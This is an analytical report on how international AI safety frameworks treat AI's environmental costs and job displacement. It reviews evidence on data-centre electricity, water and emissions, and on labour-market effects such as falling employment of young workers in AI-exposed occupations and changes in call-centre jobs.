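Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It summarises research on general-purpose AI for policymakers and recommends no policies. Leaving a harm out of the report therefore changes nobody's legal duties, but it can affect which harms ministers and officials hear about.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had separate sections on labour markets and on the environment. So did the full edition of January 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed. Both editions sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and classed labour market and environmental risks as systemic.

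"Systemic" means something different here than in EU law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to the second full edition that they use the word for risks that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. Job displacement and the electricity used by millions of chatbot conversations both easily fit that description. The 2025 edition classed environmental harm as a systemic risk, but that does not mean the EU's duties on systemic risk cover it.

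The 2025 edition warned that many people could lose their current jobs, but noted that many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the losses. It also described rapid growth in AI's use of energy, water and raw materials, with "no clear indication of slowing" despite more efficient computing. It did not rank these risks against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The February 2026 edition kept a section on labour and dropped the one on the environment. The labour section adds new evidence, including studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment and others that found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The only other section on systemic risks covers human autonomy, chiefly how AI affects an individual's thinking, choices and relationships. Its focus on individuals makes it narrower in scope than human replacement.

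Bengio and colleagues state that they narrowed the scope of the new edition to "emerging risks", which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier" of AI capabilities. In a footnote, they list environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright among the issues that the 2025 edition also addressed. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report will complement other work, including that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

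Environmental harm is therefore out of scope, for reasons unrelated to its size. It is less clear whether the report also assigns it to another body. The passage that refers readers to the UN panel mentions "broader concerns" and lists human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The environment appears only in the footnote about what the 2025 edition covered. A reader would naturally assume that the UN panel is meant to deal with it, but the report does not say so explicitly.

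The frontier criterion is also harder to apply than it looks. Job displacement belongs at the frontier because it depends on what the newest models can do, whereas electricity use depends on how much computing people do, including with old models. Yet some of AI's environmental cost does arise at the frontier. The 2026 edition attributes much of the recent progress to models that use more computing for each answer, and notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. In January 2025 Bengio had described one such model, OpenAI's o3, as relevant to energy use as well as to jobs and loss of control. The 2026 edition could therefore have kept the frontier part of the environmental cost in its scope.

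A good argument for limiting a report's scope is that covering everything would make it less useful to a busy official. The argument works only if somebody else covers what the report leaves out for the same audience.

The omission is in tension with another chapter of the same edition, in which Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk. They observe that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". Power-station smoke clearly fits this description. Their example is intimate imagery made without a person's consent, though the victim in that case can usually tell that something has happened.

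### Research priorities in the Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is meant to guide research funding. More than 100 people from companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed to the July 2026 version (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It covers only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy and states that "AI policy research is out of scope". It would therefore exclude a carbon tax or a retraining programme, however important its authors thought the problem being addressed.

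The paper includes measuring harm in its scope, and calls for field studies of AI's present effects on nine subjects, including labour, inequality and education but not the environment. Its limit to technical work does not easily explain this omission, because estimating a model's energy use is at least as technical as estimating its effect on wages. The paper also acknowledges that research on AI's effects on society is "greatly under-emphasized" because those effects are systemic and lie partly in the future.

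Jobs receive less attention in the part written for policymakers, which translates the research agenda into seven areas. One is called "AI agents in the economy", but it is about making agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) reliable and secure enough for firms to adopt. Such agents would reduce direct technical harm but might speed up job displacement if more firms adopt them.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give human replacement a firmer place than the EU's Code does. They include it under loss of control, a term they use to cover people passively giving up control as well as AI systems taking it. They describe how AI systems could gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and recommend research on how people can keep meaningful control of institutions. A slow harm can thus enter a technical agenda when researchers see it as another form of a risk they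 already study, but electricity use is not related in this way to any risk on their list.

### Monitoring as a response to structural risks

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, goes further than the other documents by rating the risks it covers. Qiao and colleagues divide them into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic risks. They place employment under social cognition and structure, an area they rate as "Limited current harm; impacts accumulate over time". They describe the actual harm from misuse and false information as substantial.

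This does rank job displacement lower, but only for current harm, and the ranking depends on tests of models, records of incidents and expert judgement. The incident figures come from the OECD's monitor, where media-reported incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. That monitor relies on news reports, which tend to miss gradual harms, so the incident records were likely to favour the first three areas.

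The paper does cite one large employment figure, from the Bank of Korea, which found that 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 had jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier. Of those losses, 268,000 were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in hiring practices. The "limited" rating is reasonable if AI caused little of the fall, but hard to justify if AI caused most of it.

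Qiao and colleagues use two dimensions, urgency and potential consequences, to decide how to respond to a harm. Urgency is higher when more harm is already occurring, when it spreads faster and when less time is left to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. A slow harm tends to score low on urgency but can score high on potential consequences, because longer duration raises the score, unlike in an assessment with a five-year horizon.

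For harms that build up gradually and have wide consequences, the paper recommends long-term monitoring by occupation and population group, followed by early changes to training and support for people changing jobs. It sets no numerical thresholds, so a government could watch the figures worsen for years and still be following the advice.

None of the five areas is environmental. The scope statement explicitly excludes military uses, acknowledging that they carry serious risks but explaining that the focus is on civilian applications. It gives no similar explanation for electricity, water or emissions, so readers cannot tell whether they were left out because the harm seemed small, because it was considered a subject for others, or because it was not seen as a safety risk.

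## How large AI's environmental cost is

Published figures can support either leaving electricity use out of a risk framework as too small a harm or including it. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text request to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), roughly what a television uses in nine seconds. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 trillion watt-hours, in 2025. Both figures can be right, because the first covers a single short task and the second covers everything that data centres do.

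### From a request to the damage

Specialised chips called accelerators do most of the calculation for a Gemini request and use 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh. Ordinary processors and memory use another 0.06 Wh. Idle machines kept ready for surges in traffic use 0.02 Wh, and cooling, power conversion and other overheads use the last 0.02 Wh.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Many data centres remove the heat by evaporating water, which saves electricity. Some operators use far more energy for cooling than Google does. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate of 30% to 40% of a site's total energy use. Power stations also use water, often far from the data centre. The paper cites another estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could have consumed 5.4 million litres of water, of which 700,000 were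 for cooling on site.

Emissions from running AI hardware depend on how the grid generates its power. Gas and coal power stations release carbon dioxide and pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, while wind turbines release neither when running.

Manufacturing chips causes some of their environmental damage. Schön and colleagues describe a process in which the first stage alone involves roughly 300 chemicals and more than 1,000 steps. Some of the gases that factories use for etching warm the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Making and transporting one of Google's accelerators releases greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as 208 to 585 kg of carbon dioxide.

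A standard server weighs about 15.8 kg and contains around a kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin and 1.2 grams of gold. AI servers need more copper. In the Indonesian province of Bangka Belitung, a major source of tin, studies have linked mining to dying coral and poorer water quality. AI's share of that damage is unknown because most electronic products contain tin.

Discarded servers add to electronic waste. Estimates for generative AI range from 1.2 to 5 million tonnes in total between 2020 and 2030. The world produces about 62 million tonnes of electronic waste every year, so even the highest estimate is less than 1% of the total over that period. However, only 22.3% of electronic waste was formally recycled in 2022, and recyclers tend to recover the bulk metals rather than the scarce ones.

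### What a life-cycle assessment counts

A life-cycle assessment tries to cover this whole chain, from raw materials through use to disposal. The assessor chooses a unit, such as one chatbot reply, and decides which stages to include. They add up the resources and emissions at each stage and convert them into a few common measures, such as grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. They also divide shared impacts, such as the emissions from making a server, among the replies. If the server produces a billion replies in its lifetime, the assessor might assign each one a billionth of those emissions.

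Estimates can change a great deal depending on what they count. One assessment of BLOOM, an openly released language model, put its emissions at 24.7 tonnes when it counted only the electricity used by the computation itself, and at 50.5 tonnes when it also counted idle machines and the manufacture of equipment. Elsworth and colleagues' estimate fell from 0.24 Wh to 0.10 Wh when they counted only the accelerators, and only in Google's most efficient data centres.

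The carbon estimate for a request also depends on the accounting method. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grids that supply the data centres, while a market-based figure also credits the company for the clean power it buys. In 2024 Google's location-based figure was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and its market-based figure was 94. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based figure and estimate 0.03 grams per request, including emissions from hardware. Using the location-based figure would raise this to about 0.09 grams.

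Neither average shows how one more data centre affects the grid. If its demand keeps a gas-fired power station open, as in the hypothetical case, the data centre causes that station's emissions, even if the rest of the grid is clean.

### Published figures for one request

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives results from a life-cycle assessment that the company carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a third figure in June 2025 without explaining what it covered.

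| Request | Electricity | Greenhouse gases | Water | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text request (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL | Training, outside networks, users' devices, water at power stations |
| 400-token reply from Le Chat (Mistral AI) | No figure | 1.14 g | 45 mL | Users' devices; training has a separate figure |
| Average ChatGPT request (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | No figure | 0.3 mL | Unknown |

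Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is about 170 times as high. Part of the difference comes from the method, because Mistral uses location-based emissions and counts indirect water use as well as cooling. Using location-based emissions for Google too would reduce the carbon ratio to about 12. The rest could reflect real differences in models, chips and grids, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how much electricity Mistral used. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, partly because there was no reliable inventory of the impacts of making its chips.

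Training and running Mistral Large 2 had produced 20,400 tonnes of emissions by January 2025. One reply from the model produces 1.14 grams, so this total equals the emissions from about 18 billion replies. A per-reply figure can therefore leave out large fixed emissions.

Google's figure has a different limitation. It is a median, so multiplying it by the number of requests gives too low a total. Elsworth and colleagues sensibly chose the median to describe a typical request, because a small share of requests, such as very long ones, use so much energy that they would distort an average.

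Ritchie observes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that estimates for ordinary text requests now seem to converge around 0.3 Wh, a tenth of a widely quoted estimate from 2023. Other tasks use much more energy. Schön and colleagues cite measurements of more than 33 Wh for a long request to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. That is about 140 times Google's median. The IEA reports that video generation, reasoning and tasks for AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text.

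### All data centres, and AI's share

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so the 485 TWh used by data centres was about 1.7% of the total. That share includes work other than AI, such as storing files, running websites and processing payments. Electricity use grew by 17% across all data centres in 2025 and by 50% at the AI-focused ones.

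The IEA's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much the AI-focused centres use. It expects all data centres to reach 950 TWh in 2030. In Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation for the IEA, AI-focused centres triple their use by 2030 while conventional ones add 40%. If A is the AI-focused centres' use in 2025, then:

3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

This gives about 170 TWh, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. Because the growth figures are rounded, the result could be anywhere from about 140 to 200 TWh. On the same assumptions, AI-focused centres would use about 510 TWh in 2030, more than half of the total for data centres. Their electricity use is an imperfect measure of AI's, since conventional centres also run some AI models.

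The IEA's forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has barely changed from the 945 TWh it projected a year earlier, because shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory chips are holding back a boom in investment. The forecast could still be too high or too low, and the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* models alternative cases with faster adoption, greater efficiency or worse bottlenecks. In 2024 the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Schön and colleagues, estimated that demand in 2030 would be 171 to 219 gigawatts. Data centres running constantly at that level would use about 1,500 to 1,900 TWh a year. If they averaged 60% of that level, an illustrative assumption, they would use about 900 to 1,150 TWh, a range that includes the IEA's forecast.

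The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) puts data centres' carbon dioxide emissions at 180 million tonnes a year, about 0.4% of the worldwide total of 41.6 billion tonnes. If AI-focused centres produce 35% of data centre emissions, in line with their share of the electricity, they emit roughly 60 million tonnes a year. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

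### From one request to a year

A simple calculation shows how far chatbot requests go towards explaining these totals. It uses ChatGPT and rests on three assumptions:

- People send 2.5 billion requests a day, the volume that OpenAI reported in 2025, on every day of the year.
- Each request uses 0.34 Wh, Altman's figure.
- Each kilowatt-hour releases 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, Google's location-based figure for 2024.

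The requests then use 850 megawatt-hours a day, or about 0.31 TWh a year, and release about 107,000 tonnes a year. With Google's market-based figure of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would be about 29,000 tonnes.

ChatGPT was already one of the most popular AI services in the world, yet 0.31 TWh is less than 0.2% of the 170 TWh estimated for AI-focused data centres. Even a hundred services of the same size would account for less than a fifth of that total. The IEA similarly estimates that simple AI text requests would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search.

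One reason for the gap is that some requests use much more energy than others. Suppose Altman's figure describes ordinary text requests, and one request in a hundred gives an AI agent a task that uses a thousand times as much energy. The total would be about 11 times as high, or 3.4 TWh. Companies also run AI without user prompts, for example to choose advertisements or recommend videos.

Developing models also takes electricity, and the final training run may be a small part of that. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, a life-cycle assessment of a model called Moshi, final training took 4% of the computing used in research and development, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Moshi is only one model, but a company that reported only its final training run would leave out its earlier experiments.

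The low figure for a chatbot request is therefore good evidence that individuals have little reason to feel guilty about asking a question. But it is a poor guide to the industry's total, and will become less reliable as agents do more of the work.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Google cut the energy used by its median request 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models. The IEA finds that energy per task across the industry has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If energy per task fell tenfold while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks.

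Greater efficiency can encourage people to use more, which cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Jevons described it in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had led to higher demand for coal. Suppose a company halves the energy used for each AI request. If requests then rise by 50%, its electricity use falls by a quarter instead of a half. If requests triple, its electricity use rises by 50%.

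Schön and colleagues distinguish three forms of rebound. A direct rebound occurs when people use an AI system more because it is efficient. An indirect rebound occurs when they spend the money or time it saves on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. An economy-wide rebound occurs when AI raises production and consumption in general. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, although the sectors likely to gain most, such as professional services, use relatively little energy for what they produce.

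The evidence for a direct rebound in AI is suggestive. Researchers at Meta reported in 2022 that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains stimulated new uses. But demand would probably have grown anyway as models improved and more people heard of them. Measuring the rebound requires an estimate of how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gains, which cannot be inferred from a company's total electricity use.

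### Grids, water and air near data centres

A global share of 1.7% does not show how much data centres affect the places where they are built. The United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data-centre electricity use. A large AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much electricity over a year as 100,000 households use, and the largest one under construction could use as much as 2 million households, according to an IEA overview of AI and electricity. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could together require 50 gigawatts. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Many of them may never open, but the grid company has to plan before it knows which ones will.

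A data centre can raise household bills where electricity supply is already tight, because the region may have to pay for new power stations and lines. Where there is spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower the price for everyone by spreading the grid's fixed costs. Kauf compares price changes between 2019 and 2024 across American states, EU countries and parts of Asia, and concludes that growth in demand does not necessarily come with higher prices. The hypothetical data centre's neighbours would pay for its power lines only if the regulator let the grid company spread the cost across its customers.

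Air pollution may become more of a concern as developers in the United States plan their own gas-fired generators to avoid waiting for grid connections. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects, but only about a fifth of them have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such generators to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Many people could live downwind, since 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the country are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. How much illness the exhaust caused would depend on the equipment, the weather and how often the generators ran.

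The harm from water use depends even more on location, because taking a litre from a dry river basin does more harm than taking one from a wet basin. Schön and colleagues cite fieldwork in rural communities that faced water shortages because of data-centre cooling. Google plans to use air cooling at new sites in areas of high water stress, which protects the local supply but generally takes more electricity. A company-wide average, such as 0.26 mL per request, doesn't show local shortages or this trade-off.

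### Emissions that AI could prevent

AI can also save energy elsewhere. It can adjust industrial processes, spot failing grid equipment and help existing power lines carry more electricity. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. By comparison, all data centres are forecast to use 950 TWh, or 3.4 exajoules, in 2030.

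On those numbers, the savings would be almost four times the environmental cost. However, the savings depend on removing barriers to adoption, while data centres are already using power. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* adds that open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, which limits the data available to AI tools. A 3% saving could also disappear if AI-driven growth raised energy demand by an amount near the top of the IEA's 1% to 4% range.

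Other uses of AI increase emissions. A tool that helps an oil company extract more oil could add more emissions than many efficient chatbots save, and measurements of electricity per request would not include them. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on Mistral's assessment, wants AI companies to account for what their customers do with the technology, for instance by disclosing what share of their customers' business is green.

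### The 2025 assessment of systemic environmental risks

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker published their assessment of such effects in December 2025, written for the German Informatics Society and funded by the federal research ministry. They define systemic environmental risks as harms to the climate, wildlife, fresh water and other natural systems that come mainly from building AI into the economy and infrastructure, and less from the resources AI itself uses. These harms spread through feedback and may be irreversible. This meaning of "systemic" is much wider than the EU AI Act's.

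Their framework has three levels:

- **Structural conditions** shape how companies develop AI. They are concentrated power, weak governance, pressure from markets, and technical opacity.
- **Risk amplification mechanisms** turn those conditions into harm. They include the rebound effect, biased data, misinformation about the environment, and path dependence, in which earlier investments make it expensive to change course.
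- **Manifested impacts** are the results, such as polluted water, the loss of local farming knowledge, or failures that spread from one system to another.

The oil and gas industry is one of three case studies. One structural condition in this case is that technology companies earn revenue from oil producers. AI creates path dependence if it lowers the cost of finding and extracting oil, because producers then stay competitive for longer. The impact is extra extraction and the emissions from burning the oil. The two experts interviewed for this case acknowledged that AI also helps to find methane leaks, but thought that companies mostly used it to increase production.

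Schön and colleagues' method is better suited to identifying possible harms than to measuring them. They reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol, and one of them selected the sources. They interviewed six experts, two for each case study, to illustrate the framework rather than test it, and did not ask them for probabilities. They acknowledge that large-scale disruption of ecosystems remains unquantified.

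The evidence for the framework's effects is also uneven. Researchers have documented rebound effects in many industries, while a failure that spreads from one AI system through an entire food supply is still hypothetical. Leaving these effects out of an estimate amounts to assuming they are zero, which is hard to defend, but the assessment gives no basis for another number.

### What can be undone

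Some of the damage ends soon after its cause does. If a data centre closes, its electricity demand ends that day, and the air nearby clears once the generators stop. Rivers may recover within a season or two, although some groundwater takes far longer to replenish. Households can get refunds, but people who became chronically ill may not recover.

Carbon dioxide lasts much longer. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. In the IEA's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades before returning to that level by 2100. Species that die out in the meantime will not return when temperatures fall. Data centres cause a small part of this warming, and their part is no easier to reverse than the rest.

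Damage from making the hardware varies in the same way. People can replant land around a mine, though tin mining leaves sandy soil with few nutrients. Recyclers can recover gold and copper from old servers if somebody collects the servers. Wastewater from chip factories contains PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which do not break down and can build up in the environment.

A decision to build a data centre or power station can in principle be reversed, but doing so costs more after construction. A data centre typically lasts about 20 years. If a developer builds one in 2027 with its own gas-fired generators, the generators could still be running in 2047 unless someone pays to replace them.

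## How far AI is displacing people from work

Job displacement is harder to measure than electricity use, because no record shows which jobs would exist without AI. Most of the research covers the United States. Payroll data up to June 2026 show no general loss of jobs there, but a widening shortfall of young workers in occupations whose tasks AI can do. Researchers disagree about how much of that shortfall AI caused.

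### From tasks to jobs

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A call-centre worker, for example, looks up accounts, answers routine questions, calms angry callers and writes notes. In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's model, automation moves some tasks from people to machines, so each unit of output needs less labour. Employment can still remain steady if lower costs raise demand enough, or if employers create new tasks for people, such as checking an AI system's answers.

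Suppose a call centre has 100 workers, and AI takes over tasks that filled 30% of their time. Once the centre has reorganised the work, it needs 70 people for the same number of calls. If calls rise by 20%, it needs 84 people, and if they rise by 60%, it needs 112. It would still need all 100 workers if calls rose by about 43%, since 100 ÷ 70 is about 1.43.

Calls would have to rise a lot to keep everyone employed. If wages make up 60% of the centre's costs, the price of a call falls by only 18%, even if the software is free and clients receive the whole saving. New tasks reduce the rise needed. With ten people checking the AI's answers, the centre would employ 94 people after a 20% rise in calls.

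AI can also help with a task without taking it over. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan, cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced workers gained the most. An employer could use that gain to shorten queues, take on more clients or leave vacancies unfilled.

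### Exposure, adoption, hiring, layoffs and pay

Exposure is the extent to which AI could do or speed up a job's tasks, and adoption is the extent to which people use it for them. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined the two into a measure of "observed exposure", using records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. For computer and mathematical occupations, they put theoretical exposure at 94% but observed exposure at only 33%. High theoretical exposure is therefore weak evidence that anybody has lost work.

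An employer that adopts AI may hire fewer people, lay some off, pay them less or do none of these. High staff turnover makes it easy to shrink without layoffs. American contact centres lose 30% to 45% of their staff each year, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). At the lower rate, a centre could shrink by a tenth in about four months by not replacing people who leave, and a count of layoffs would not include those lost jobs.

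The evidence on how AI affects pay is conflicting. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and no detectable effect on employment. It estimates the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The largest American payroll study finds instead that employment has adjusted but base pay has not. A change in the mix of staff does not easily explain the difference, because hiring fewer junior workers would raise an occupation's average pay.

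### Young workers in exposed occupations

That payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The August 2026 version follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and tracked employment in each group by age.

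Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

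Employers produced this gap by hiring less, and people already in work mostly kept their jobs. Young workers left or lost jobs less often than in 2022, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

The study's best evidence that AI played a part comes from how people use it. Anthropic's data separate conversations in which Claude does a task from those in which it helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude often did the task itself, and this association weakened steadily with age. Where people mainly used Claude for help, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. A general slump in hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

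Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. These are their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25:

| What the comparison holds constant | Employment change in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
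| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves it, and the range then includes zero. Demand for young graduates may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may mainly do graduates' work, in which case holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The payroll records cannot distinguish between these explanations.

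The data have two further weaknesses. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, though by November 2022 the gap was roughly back to its earlier level. The sample also contains too many large firms, and national surveys show a smaller divergence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

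Government data support the general pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, compared combinations of industry and state, such as finance in Ohio, by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring fell immediately, which makes AI alone a less likely explanation, since few firms can have reorganised around a chatbot within months. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation.

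### Studies of the whole labour market

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab report that the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed remarkably steady since ChatGPT's release. Unemployed people had also not become more likely to come from exposed jobs. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

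These results are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of its sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point divergence, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2% of employment in the sample. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also inferred a slight effect on overall unemployment, because they found that employment fell with exposure only among younger workers.

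Unemployment among new graduates has not jumped. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a national household survey to compare the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 followed its usual seasonal pattern. Including those who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no statistically significant increase in 2026. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment can stay level while openings in occupations exposed to AI disappear.

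Claims for unemployment benefit measure layoffs more directly. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from AI-exposed occupations up to May 2026. But claims rose among college-educated workers in those occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. In the tracker's September update, claims from high-exposure occupations averaged 49,900 a month by one measure of exposure and 65,300 by another, and both averages were falling. New graduates who have never had a job generally cannot claim, so these figures reveal little about reduced hiring.

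Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, detected no effect on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found a 14% relative decline in young workers' hiring, but it was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI, but these results are similar to those of outside researchers, including the Dallas Fed.

More recent analyses suggest a wider effect. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis in which unemployment rose with AI exposure in finance, administration and other fields outside technology. Another analyst found that productivity growth in the three sectors that use AI most had increased from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022. But productivity is output divided by labour, so it also rises when a firm cuts staff for reasons unrelated to AI and maintains its output.

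### Call centres in the Philippines and worldwide

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to show displacement, because much of their work is conversation and record-keeping. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the world's call-centre workforce 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

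The Philippine contact center industry, one of the world's largest, grew from 1.62 million workers in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to trade association figures reported in Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). The association expects 1.73 million in 2026.

Both sources can be right if companies are moving calls to the Philippines from more expensive countries. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to Contact Center Pipeline, while the Philippines gained about 60,000 jobs in 2025 alone. Nobody has shown that these are the same jobs, but offshoring could account for much of the American decline.

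The figures also count different things. The Philippine total covers "business process management" as well as call centre work, and this can include financial analysis or healthcare administration. The total could therefore grow even if employers were cutting telephone staff. Revelio Labs finds that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT's release, while other white-collar work has grown. If that applies to the Philippines, the growth there may be coming from office work.

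Growth in the Philippines does not rule out displacement there. The association forecasts that revenue per worker will rise from about $20,000 to between $21,000 and $22,000 in 2026, according to a report carried by MEXC. Combined with the forecast that staff will grow by about 3%, this implies that revenue will grow by roughly 8% to 13%. Without AI, the same growth in business might have required more people, although higher prices or a move into more specialised services would also raise revenue per worker.

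The industry has also lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, a total that includes information technology services. The Straits Times points out that the original target required growth of 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025, so the industry may simply have corrected an unrealistic plan. Proposed American restrictions on offshoring could also discourage expansion.

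How the industry develops depends on demand, as in the example of the 100 workers. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls to answer is fixed, and that people cost $2 to $10 per call while AI agents will cost pennies. If the number is fixed, each call that AI handles leaves one fewer for a person. The essay also concedes that some companies dismissed their staff and soon rehired them, because the technology was not good enough and customers preferred people.

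AI may be causing some of the offshoring. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when they can trade language more easily. If translation software lets a company move a job from Ohio to Manila, the worker in Ohio loses it to both AI and offshoring. The worker in Manila gains it partly because of AI, so a worldwide headcount would show no change.

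### Interest rates, over-hiring and employers' explanations

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes two 2026 studies in which job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. One of the studies argues that the timing fits interest rates better than AI. American rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before the release, and companies that depend on investment often hire less when borrowing becomes more expensive.

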